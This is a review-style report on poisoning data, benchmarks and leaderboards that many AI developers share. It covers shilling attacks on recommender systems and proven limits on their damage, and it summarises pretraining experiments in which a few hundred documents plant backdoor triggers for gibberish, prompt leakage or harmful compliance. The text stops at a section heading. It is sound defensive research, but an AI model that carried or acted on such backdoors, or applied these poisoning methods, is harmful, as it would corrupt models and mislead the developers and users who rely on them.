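# Poisoning the data, benchmarks and ratings that many AI developers share

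## What AI developers share and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone deliberately adds or alters data so that a model trained on it, or a score computed from it, goes wrong in a way the attacker wants. Much of the research considers one attacker and one model. But the companies and research groups that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) use many of the same materials, including copies of the public web, open collections of questions and answers, well-known tests and public rankings. This report uses *shared signal* to mean any dataset, benchmark, ranking or score that several developers use to train, select or judge their models. An attacker who corrupts a shared signal might harm several developers' models at once.

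### How a model takes in outside data

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of general text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but works poorly as an assistant. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. *Position* (2025), an essay on evaluating base models, describes two common sub-stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on user instructions paired with target responses. In preference tuning, it trains on instructions that each come with a preferred response and a rejected one, and it learns to produce responses more like the preferred ones.

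The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models, so they make a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage with 50 billion or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training came last and used only a small part of the computing power.

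Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) also guide many of the choices developers make while building a model. To decide how much of each source to use in pretraining, the Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored them all on a suite of benchmark tasks, and fitted a statistical model to predict which mixture would do best. The team took steps to keep test questions out of the training data, but the benchmark scores still influenced what the final model was trained on.

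Finally, a finished model can look up information while people are using it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes training datasets, which shape a model's parameters once, from retrieval corpora, which are document collections that a running system searches for context. Operators can update a retrieval corpus without changing the model. An attacker who corrupts one therefore doesn't need a training run to affect the system, but the operator can undo the damage by deleting the bad documents. Deleting training data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

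### Four kinds of shared signal

Web text is the largest shared source by volume. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages. Baack (2024) argues in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that the archive has become foundational to language models. A Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for newer models, whose developers often disclose little about their data.

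Most developers train on a curated corpus, either an existing one or their own, rather than the raw crawl. *Data curation* means extracting the text from web pages, filtering out junk and removing duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) released DCLM, a pool of 240 trillion tokens from all Common Crawl data before 2023, along with a filtered set of 3.8 trillion. Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, starts from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and web pages from them make up 76.1% of the final mix.

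These corpora share more than raw material. The Olmo team took extracted text directly from the DCLM pool where it could. It also followed DCLM in using OpenHermes-2.5, an open instruction dataset, among the examples of good text for training its quality classifier, the program that scores web pages. A fault in OpenHermes-2.5 could therefore affect which web pages end up in pretraining corpora. Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawls. Tampering with Common Crawl's archive would not affect those crawls, though a poisoned page on the live web might reach them as well as Common Crawl.

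Instruction and preference datasets are far smaller, and people make many of them by hand. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 samples. Each sample contains a conversation, two responses from different models, and a preference based on the views of three to five annotators, on a scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". NVIDIA used the dataset to train reward models, which automatically score a chat model's answers to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. A bad sample can therefore influence a chat model that never trained on it directly.

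Dataset builders also borrow heavily from each other. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open post-training datasets rework existing ones. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read documentation and trace 83 popular datasets back to their sources. They found 430 datasets connected by 971 links, each marking where one dataset drew on another. One collection of mathematics problems, hendrycks_math, fed directly into 19 others. It is less clear how much commercial developers depend on these shared datasets. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that the French company Mistral said only that its 7B model used instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its own models to generate instruction data for V3.

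One shared benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, writes a change, and passes if hidden tests pass. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the score became a standard figure in announcements of new models after the benchmark's release in August 2024.

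Rankings and reputation scores are the fourth kind. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the *Bradley-Terry model* to turn those votes into one rating per AI model. If models A and B have ratings a and b, the formula puts the chance that A wins at e^a / (e^a + e^b), and the site computes the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. A model that wins half its comparisons against strong opponents therefore ranks above one that wins half against weak ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2 million comparisons up to April 2025, describes the Arena as the standard way to compare models at the time.

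Arena votes can also be used as training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares public preference datasets for training reward models, and two of them are releases of Arena votes. One false vote could in principle distort a ranking and later enter someone's training data.

AI developers and their systems can also rely on cruder popularity scores. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of user approval. Li, Shang and colleagues chose their 83 datasets partly by downloads and likes on Hugging Face. Stars on the code-hosting site GitHub serve a similar purpose for software, and a coding agent that compares star counts before choosing a library relies on a reputation score during deployment.

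### What counts as poisoning

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim trains on it with its own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and hands over a corrupted model. Attacks on shared signals are data poisoning. The review's definition covers only training, but it makes sense to include fake votes on a leaderboard, since they also corrupt data that developers rely on.

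A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is in the input. Early attacks on language models used meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers. A trigger can also be more abstract, such as a type of sentence structure. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. Some poisoning attacks don't plant a backdoor. For example, an attacker might just want a model to describe some company favourably whenever the company comes up.

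The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger. The rate needs to be compared with that of an unpoisoned model, because a rate of 30% shows little effect from poisoning if an unpoisoned model does the same thing 25% of the time.

The *poison rate* is the fraction of a dataset that the attacker controls, and is easily confused with the number of poisoned items. At a rate of 0.01%, an attacker would control about four of HelpSteer3's records, but about 315,000 of the 3.15 billion web documents in the Dolma 3 mix.

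*Correlated failure* means that several models fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. If two models each fail on 10% of inputs, independently, both fail on about 1%. If both fail on 6%, something links their failures. The cause need not be an attacker, and three other problems can look a lot like poisoning.

Innocent errors can also distort a shared benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. The rate for the full set is probably lower, since OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, but the roughly 82 flawed problems it found alone make up 16% of the set. Nobody planted these flaws, but they distorted the score of every developer who used the test.

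Test-set contamination happens when benchmark questions or answers get into training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three companies' models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for signs of it, and each model could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Contamination can also pass from one dataset to another. Li, Shang and colleagues found that Caco-1.3M had inherited 37.95% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math from upstream datasets, although it does not list Omni-Math as a source.

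Some developers also game their own scores. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena scores are noisy, so the highest of 27 will tend to overstate the model's quality even if all the versions are equally good and every vote is honest. Gaming and poisoning can overlap, since a developer that bought fake votes would be doing both. Intent separates poisoning from error and contamination, but it is often hard to establish from the data alone.

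### From one poisoned source to many models

For one attack to hurt many developers, four things have to hold:

1. Entry: the poison gets into the source.
2. Take-up: several developers use the part of the source that contains it.
3. Survival: it gets through each developer's separate processing.
4. Effect: it changes each of the resulting models in a similar way.

Entry is common to all the developers. The rest can go differently at each one.

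Common Crawl prioritises pages near the centre of the web's network of links, so it may never collect a new page that nothing links to. An attacker would presumably do better to add text to an established site.

Whether a poisoned page reaches a developer depends partly on when it was planted. The DCLM pool has nothing from after 2022, and Dolma 3's web text stops at the end of 2024, so neither release can contain a page planted in the August 2026 crawl. A developer who uses a derived dataset may unknowingly take in a poisoned source that the dataset was built from.

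The Olmo team's heuristic filters cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication then cut those to 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original number. Many of the removed documents were duplicates, so a text that appears only once has a better than one in 26 chance of surviving. The team then repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times, which would multiply any poison that looked like good writing.

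Other developers would process the same planted page differently. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not across snapshots, because removing them across all 96 had brought little improvement. A page that stayed online for years could therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times, whereas Dolma 3's deduplication would leave one copy. Even groups that use the same published corpus can process it differently. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes training on the Dolma 3 mix without applying the step that removes repeated passages, which affects 14.3% of the web documents.

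Preference data goes through different checks. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept the three annotations of each sample that agreed most and dropped the sample if even those were far apart. This would usually exclude a lone hostile annotator when a sample has five annotators, but when it has only three, a mildly dishonest score stays in and shifts the average.

Leaderboards are easier for the attacker in this respect. Every developer sees the same score without filtering it, so take-up and survival require almost no effort. Most of the difficulty is in getting false votes counted.

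The contamination of SWE-bench Verified was a rough, unplanned test of whether text can pass from a public source into several developers' models. Text from public code repositories got into the training data of three rival companies, survived whatever processing each applied, and left all three models able to reproduce parts of it. This is weak evidence about attacks, because people copy and discuss these popular projects across the web, and an attacker's text would normally be much rarer.

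Deliberate attacks are hard to test from end to end, so researchers usually test one or two steps and assume the others. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that a very large literature presumes the attacker can already modify the dataset, and it tests that presumption. Experiments that train models on poisoned text mostly measure the poison's effect, because the researchers insert it themselves. If they give the same poisoned data to several different models, they also learn how similar the effect is. Simulations on recorded votes show how far a given number of false votes would move a ranking, usually assuming that the site counts them. Measurements of whether models make the same mistakes involve no attacker. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time in the laboratory may therefore have almost no chance of reaching a real corpus,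 and poison that gets into a corpus easily may have no effect on the models trained on it.

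## What research on recommender systems shows about fake ratings

Recommender systems suggest films, books or products to a website's users, often based on other users' ratings. Like the data sources that AI developers share, they are vulnerable because strangers supply the data and some of those strangers stand to profit from corrupting it. Researchers have published attacks on recommender systems since at least 2002. They have measured how much damage a given number of fake users can do and proved some limits on that damage.

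### How collaborative filtering works

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what a user will like from the ratings of other users. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with a reader, Alice, and an author, Eve, who wants the system to recommend her book, Item 6. The table shows part of the example. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the correlation between each user's ratings and Alice's (1 means they rise and fall together perfectly).

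| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? | |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.97 |

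A user-based nearest-neighbour algorithm finds the users most similar to Alice and predicts her rating of Item 6 from theirs. Without the fake profiles, her nearest neighbour is User 3, who hated the book, so the prediction is 0.0. After Eve adds her fake profiles, the nearest neighbour is Fake 1 and the prediction is 1.0. Using three neighbours wouldn't protect Alice, because two of the three would be fake and a plain average would be 0.67.

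An item-based algorithm compares columns instead of rows. It finds items that users rated in much the same pattern as Item 6, and predicts Alice's rating of Item 6 from her ratings of those items. This is harder for Eve to manipulate because, although she can write whole rows, most of the ratings in each column come from honest users.

### The parts of a fake profile

A *shilling attack* inserts fake user profiles into a rating system to make it recommend an item more often (a *push*) or less often (a *nuke*). Each fake profile gives the *target item* the highest possible rating for a push, or the lowest for a nuke. It also rates some *filler items* so that it resembles a real user. This resemblance is also how the profile influences a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which bases each user's recommendations on the ratings of similar users.

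The classic attacks differ in how the attacker chooses the filler ratings:

- In a random attack, the filler ratings scatter around the average of all ratings on the site. The attacker needs to know almost nothing.
- In an average attack, each filler rating scatters around that particular item's average. The attacker needs the average for every item used, which many sites publish.
- In a bandwagon attack, the fake gives top ratings to a few blockbusters and random ratings to other fillers. Many real users have rated the blockbusters, so the fake has something in common with most of them. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, point out that the attacker needs no data from the site at all, only a rough idea of what is popular.

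The same fillers can be used to promote an item (a push) or demote it (a nuke). More recent attacks compute the fake ratings by optimisation or train a neural network to produce them. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software library for testing such attacks, reports that the neural ones work better on real datasets than the classic ones. It also notes that attacks based on direct optimisation require knowledge of the type of recommender the victim uses and generalise poorly to other types. That would make it harder to attack several systems at once.

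### How much damage a few fake users do

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested random and average attacks on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. The data held about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, on a scale from 1 to 5. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film, and pushed or nuked a set of 22 target films ranging from an unreleased one with no ratings to one with 2,654. Then they measured how far the predicted ratings of the targets moved. With 100 fake users, or 1.3% of all users, the average changes were:

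| Attack | User-based algorithm | Item-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Random push | +0.83 | +0.07 |
| Average push | +1.30 | +0.47 |
| Random nuke | −0.76 | +0.09 |
| Average nuke | −0.96 | −0.36 |

Most of the damage came from the first few fakes. In the average attack, 25 of them raised the user-based algorithm's predictions by 1.03 points, and increasing their number to 100 added only another 0.27. The random nuke attack, which was meant to lower predictions, slightly raised them on the item-based algorithm, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

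They also counted how many of the target films appeared in each user's top 40 recommendations, because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. Under the user-based algorithm, the lists contained a mean of 0.57 target films before the attack. The average push with 100 fakes raised that number by 1,918%, to about 11.5 of the 22 targets. Under the item-based algorithm, no attack raised the mean to one.

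A shared poisoned source does not always cause correlated failure. In this comparison, both algorithms were nearest-neighbour methods with similar accuracy and received the same fake ratings, but one failed badly and the other was barely affected.

The global share of fakes, 1.3%, also makes the attack look more efficient than it was, because a film's prediction depends on who has rated that film. One of the targets had seven real ratings, so 100 fakes supplied 93% of its ratings, but they supplied under 4% for the most popular target. Lam and Riedl found that less popular films were much easier to push into the user-based top 40. They advised operators to protect new items in particular, for example by starting them off with ratings from professional critics.

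The attacks raised the average prediction error by at most 0.023 points, so an operator who watched only that figure could easily miss them. But these fakes would have been easy to catch in another way, because they rated all 3,404 films, which hardly any real person does. Lam and Riedl also looked for real shilling of new films on MovieLens, because a user was convinced it was happening, but found no evidence of it.

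Item-based algorithms lost their advantage under a more targeted attack. Mobasher and colleagues tested them on a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 users and 1,682 films, and varied the share of fake profiles up to 15%. The average and bandwagon attacks had only modest effects. They then tried a *segmented attack*, which targets people with a particular taste. They selected users who had given 4 or 5 points to at least three of five films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*). The fake profiles gave top ratings to such films and to the target, and low ratings to everything else, so the item-based algorithm treated the target as similar to films that horror fans love. Even when fakes made up 1% of profiles, or about ten users, the target appeared in horror fans' recommendations far more often than before, though the effect on users in general was much smaller. A later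 study, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concluded that user-based and item-based algorithms are both highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that hybrids, which also use information about the items themselves, may do better.

### A limit on average distortion

In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) looked for a guarantee that would cover every possible attack, including those not yet invented. In their model, a system stores rating profiles. Manipulators created a fraction r of them, and honest users created the rest. For each new user, the algorithm uses these profiles and the user's own ratings so far to assign a probability to each rating the user might give the next product.

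*Distortion* measures how far the fake profiles change these predictions. Yan and Van Roy imagine a user who starts with no ratings and tries products one after another, rating each by a random draw from the prediction that the algorithm would make from honest data alone. At each step they compare that prediction, p, with the prediction q that the algorithm makes from all the data. They measure the gap by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory:

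D(p‖q) = the sum, over all possible ratings u, of p(u) × ln(p(u)/q(u))

The divergence is zero if the two predictions agree, and it is large if q gives a low probability to ratings that are likely under p. The distortion is the expected divergence, averaged over the first n products.

The guarantee covers algorithms that are *linear*. An algorithm is linear if the distribution it learns from two sets of profiles together is simply the weighted average of the distributions it would learn from each set alone. With a fraction r of fakes, this means:

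combined distribution = (1 − r) × honest distribution + r × fake distribution

For every linear algorithm, Yan and Van Roy proved that

distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

The bound holds for any number of products, in any order, and for any fake ratings, even if the manipulators work together and know the algorithm and every honest rating in advance.

The expected gaps over the first n products add up to the divergence between the honest and combined distributions over whole sequences of n ratings. The combined distribution contains the honest one with weight 1 − r, so it gives any sequence at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest distribution gives it. The ratio p/q of a sequence's honest probability to its combined probability is therefore at most 1/(1 − r), and the logarithm of that ratio is at most ln(1/(1 − r)). Dividing by n gives the bound.

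The total distortion a user will meet has a fixed limit, however many products they rate. The limit is 0.105 if 10% of profiles are fake and 0.693 if half are. Each time the fake profiles cause a bad prediction, the user's actual rating is evidence against those profiles, and the algorithm gives them less weight from then on.

To turn this into accuracy, Yan and Van Roy use a second measure, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is at most the square root of half the distortion, which gives

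√((1/(2n)) × ln(1/(1 − r)))

If users only like or dislike things, this is also a cap on the average drop in the share of correct predictions. When 10% of profiles are fake (r = 0.1) and a user has rated 21 products (n = 21), the cap is √(ln(1/0.9)/42), or about 0.050. A system that is right 80% of the time without manipulation would then be right at least about 75% of the time. Yan and Van Roy suggest that a site could ask new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything. If half the profiles were fake, the same guarantee would take 139 ratings.

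Yan and Van Roy construct a case showing that nearest-neighbour algorithms have no such guarantee. All honest users agree that odd-numbered products are good (1) and even-numbered ones are bad (0). The products come in pairs, and each honest user rates a different set of pairs, so that every possible set occurs once. For each honest user, the manipulators add a fake profile that copies the user's ratings and, in the pairs the user skipped, rates the odd-numbered product 0 and the even-numbered one 1.

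Suppose a new user has rated the first few pairs and the algorithm has to predict their rating of the next odd-numbered product. The best-matching profiles that rate this product form three groups of equal size: honest profiles, the fakes that copied those profiles, and fakes whose honest originals skipped it. The last group rates it wrongly, so the prediction is 2/3 when it should be 1. The root-mean-square distortion stays at 0.24 however many products the user rates, because each honest profile that still matches has a corresponding fake that matches just as well. For a linear algorithm with the same split of honest and fake data, the bound on distortion is down to 0.06 after 100 ratings.

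Yan and Van Roy also ran a test on real ratings from Netflix. They sampled 5,000 users and 500 films, used 4,000 of the users as honest training data, and kept 1,000 for testing. To these they added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, which made 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each fake gave the top rating to the same 250 films and drew its other ratings from each film's real distribution. They compared three algorithms:

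- Kernel density estimation, which is linear, weights every stored profile by how well it fits the user's ratings so far.
- Naive Bayes learns a set of user groups with different rating habits. It is only asymptotically linear, meaning that it approaches linear behaviour as the data grows, and its theoretical guarantee is weaker. It requires honest and fake profiles to be independent draws from fixed distributions, which rules out an attacker who adapts to the honest data.
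- A nearest-neighbour algorithm used the ten most similar profiles.

Distortion under the first two methods always stayed below the bound, while under nearest-neighbour it went far above it. The robust methods didn't sacrifice accuracy. For users with long histories, naive Bayes had the lowest prediction error of the three on clean data and nearest-neighbour had the highest, though none was competitive with Netflix's own system. However, the fakes followed a recipe that earlier papers had found effective mainly against nearest-neighbour methods. The theorem covers cleverer attacks on the linear algorithm, but the experiment doesn't show how close such attacks would come to the bound.

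Yan and Van Roy acknowledge a larger gap, which is that the bound does not limit how much fake ratings can distort predictions for any single product. Suppose that 10% of profiles are fake and are identical to honest ones except that they all like the target product. If 20% of honest users would like it, a linear algorithm predicts a 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28% chance that a user will like it. This prediction does not improve as the user rates other products, because the fake and honest profiles do not differ in those ratings.

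An attacker who targets a particular audience can do much better than that. Suppose 5% of honest users are horror fans, and fakes imitating horror fans make up 5% of all profiles. Once a user's ratings identify them as a horror fan, the matching profiles are those of honest horror fans, which make up 4.75% of all profiles (5% of 95%), and the fakes, which make up 5%. The fakes therefore have just over half the weight. This doesn't violate the theorem, which averages over all honest users and everything they rate, because most honest users are not horror fans.

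### Making raters earn their influence

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) takes a different approach that borrows from prediction markets. Its *influence limiter* records how far each rating moves the prediction for a given user. If that user later rates the item, the algorithm can work out whether the rater made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the most harm they could do is no greater than the good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance.

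If an attacker can create at most m fake identities and the site will tolerate total damage c, each new rater gets an allowance of c/m. No identity can do more than c/m of net harm, so all m together can do no more than c. With m = 1,000 and c = 1, each newcomer starts with 0.001. Unlike many defences, this one needs no assumption about what share of raters are honest. It also gives raters who want as much influence as possible an incentive to rate honestly.

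The drawback is that the system also mostly ignores honest newcomers' ratings until they have proved themselves. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(m/c). If c = 1, going from 1,000 possible fakes to a million therefore only doubles this limit. They also proved that no other method could avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, the only safe option is to ignore all ratings.

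The limit has two loopholes. It applies to net harm, so a patient attacker can build up credit with accurate ratings and then use it all on one item. The algorithm also counts only a rating's immediate effect, not how it might skew predictions after other people's ratings come in. Resnick and Sami thought attackers could exploit this fairly easily, since the filtering algorithms are well known.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) offers a similar guarantee for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. Its proposed protocol limits the damage each malicious member can do, and the worst-case loss to each user doesn't grow with the size of the community.

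### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

None of these papers applies its results to AI training data or model rankings, so the correspondence in this table is an inference.

| Recommender system | Preference data | Voting leaderboard | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Annotator | Voter | Website or author |
| Item | Answer to a prompt | AI model | Claim |
| Rating | Preference score | Vote | Page that supports or disputes the claim |
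| Target item | Kind of answer to favour | Model to promote or demote | Claim to spread |
| Filler ratings | Honest scores on other samples | Honest votes on other models | Ordinary pages on other subjects |

Research on recommender systems offers some precedent for web text. Resnick and Sami count links and browsing as implicit ratings, and they list search engines among recommender systems. Burke and colleagues compare fake ratings with search-engine spam, where a page's author adds misleading keywords to attract visitors. They credit much of Google's success to combining a page's content with a measure of authority based on other people's judgements, so that a misleading page had to pass both checks. A developer who filters a web crawl by writing quality alone checks the content but not the authority.

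The finding about obscure films probably applies to training text too. A claim that few pages discuss is like a film with seven ratings, and an attacker could supply most of the training text about it by contributing a tiny share of the whole corpus. This is a reason to be wary of poison rates calculated over an entire dataset.

The fillers would do a different job, though. In a nearest-neighbour recommender, they give the fake its influence. A leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena computes one rating per model for everybody, so a false vote counts whether or not the voter resembles anyone else, and honest votes on other models would mainly help the voter escape notice. (Simulations of such attacks come later, as do tests of algorithms for detecting fake profiles.)

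Yan and Van Roy's bound is harder to apply to language models. A model that had learned the distribution of its training text perfectly would be linear in their sense, because the distribution of a mixed corpus is the weighted average of the distributions of its parts, but real training only approximates this. Developers also change the weights when they repeat some pages, as the Olmo team did, so the fraction r that the model trains on can be several times the fraction that the attacker planted.

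Even for a perfectly linear model, the bound would limit only the average distortion. Someone who poisons training data usually has one target, such as a company to praise or a piece of insecure code to spread, and doesn't need to change anything else. A model could stay well within the bound, score normally on every benchmark and still be wrong about the target every time.

The influence limiter needs raters who keep an identity and build up a record. Paid annotators do, and a developer could limit each annotator's influence until their scores had agreed with trusted ones often enough. Logged-in voters do to some extent, but most people who write web text don't. A developer could keep records for domain names instead, but an attacker can register new ones or post on an old site that has a good record. Resnick and Sami's impossibility result is then relevant, because a developer who can't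 cap the number of fake identities can't have both safety and the information from honest newcomers. The limiter also relies on the user eventually rating the item. Web claims often get no such later check, and agreement between pages is a poor substitute when an attacker may have written several of them.

The last difficulty is that a trained model has no counterpart to a user's growing rating history. In a recommender, each new rating from an honest user helps to expose the fakes. Users' corrections don't change a language model's parameters unless the developer trains it again. The nearest equivalent is the text of a conversation, since a longer prompt gives the model more evidence about which part of its training data is relevant. But an attacker can exploit this with a backdoor trigger, which appears in the poisoned examples and almost nowhere else, so it works like a rating history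 that only the fakes match. In a linear model, the trigger would shift nearly all of the weight to the poisoned data. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the user's history comes from the honest distribution, where the trigger hardly ever occurs.

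## Experiments that pretrain models on poisoned web text

Pretraining experiments test the poison's effect on a model, the last of the four steps between a poisoned source and a harmed model. Researchers mix a known amount of poison into web text, train a language model on it from scratch, and compare it with a model trained without the poison. This is expensive, so there are few such studies, and most use models that are small by commercial standards.

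### Poison that survives post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in pretraining text still affects a model after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 100 billion tokens each. Every model then went through instruction tuning and preference tuning on clean data. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or about 100 million tokens, and taught each model one of four behaviours:

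- Denial of service: a trigger makes the model produce gibberish.
- Context extraction: a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private information.
- Jailbreaking: a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- Belief manipulation: the model favours one product over a rival, or a false statement over a true one, without any trigger.

All of these except jailbreaking survived post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' output was as coherent as clean models' output. The jailbreaking trigger changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text, but didn't make them measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues suspected their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

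They then tried the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so lowering the poison rate also lowered the amount of poison, and the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered.

### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They planted the gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half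 and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500).

To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

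The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model. If that percentage determined whether the attack worked, the largest model should have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

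Souly and colleagues checked the result on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at different points in its training. They resumed pretraining from these copies and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied several conditions:

- Poison rate: at rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.
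- Concentration: a model updates its parameters after each batch of examples. When a batch contained a higher share of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.
- Timing: copies from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and near the end all learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches.
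- Later clean training: training on clean text alone gradually weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, using datasets of very different sizes. A formula that fitted their results was:

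attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, the exponent approaches zero and n stops mattering. Under this formula, an attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate with a dataset of 100,000 examples than with one of 1,000. Souly and colleagues caution that small changes in the data could have produced a different formula. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

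The 72 gibberish models had no post-training, so the figure of 250 applies to base models. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor. This test favoured the defender, because the new examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer usually wouldn't know.

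### Why more data gives no protection

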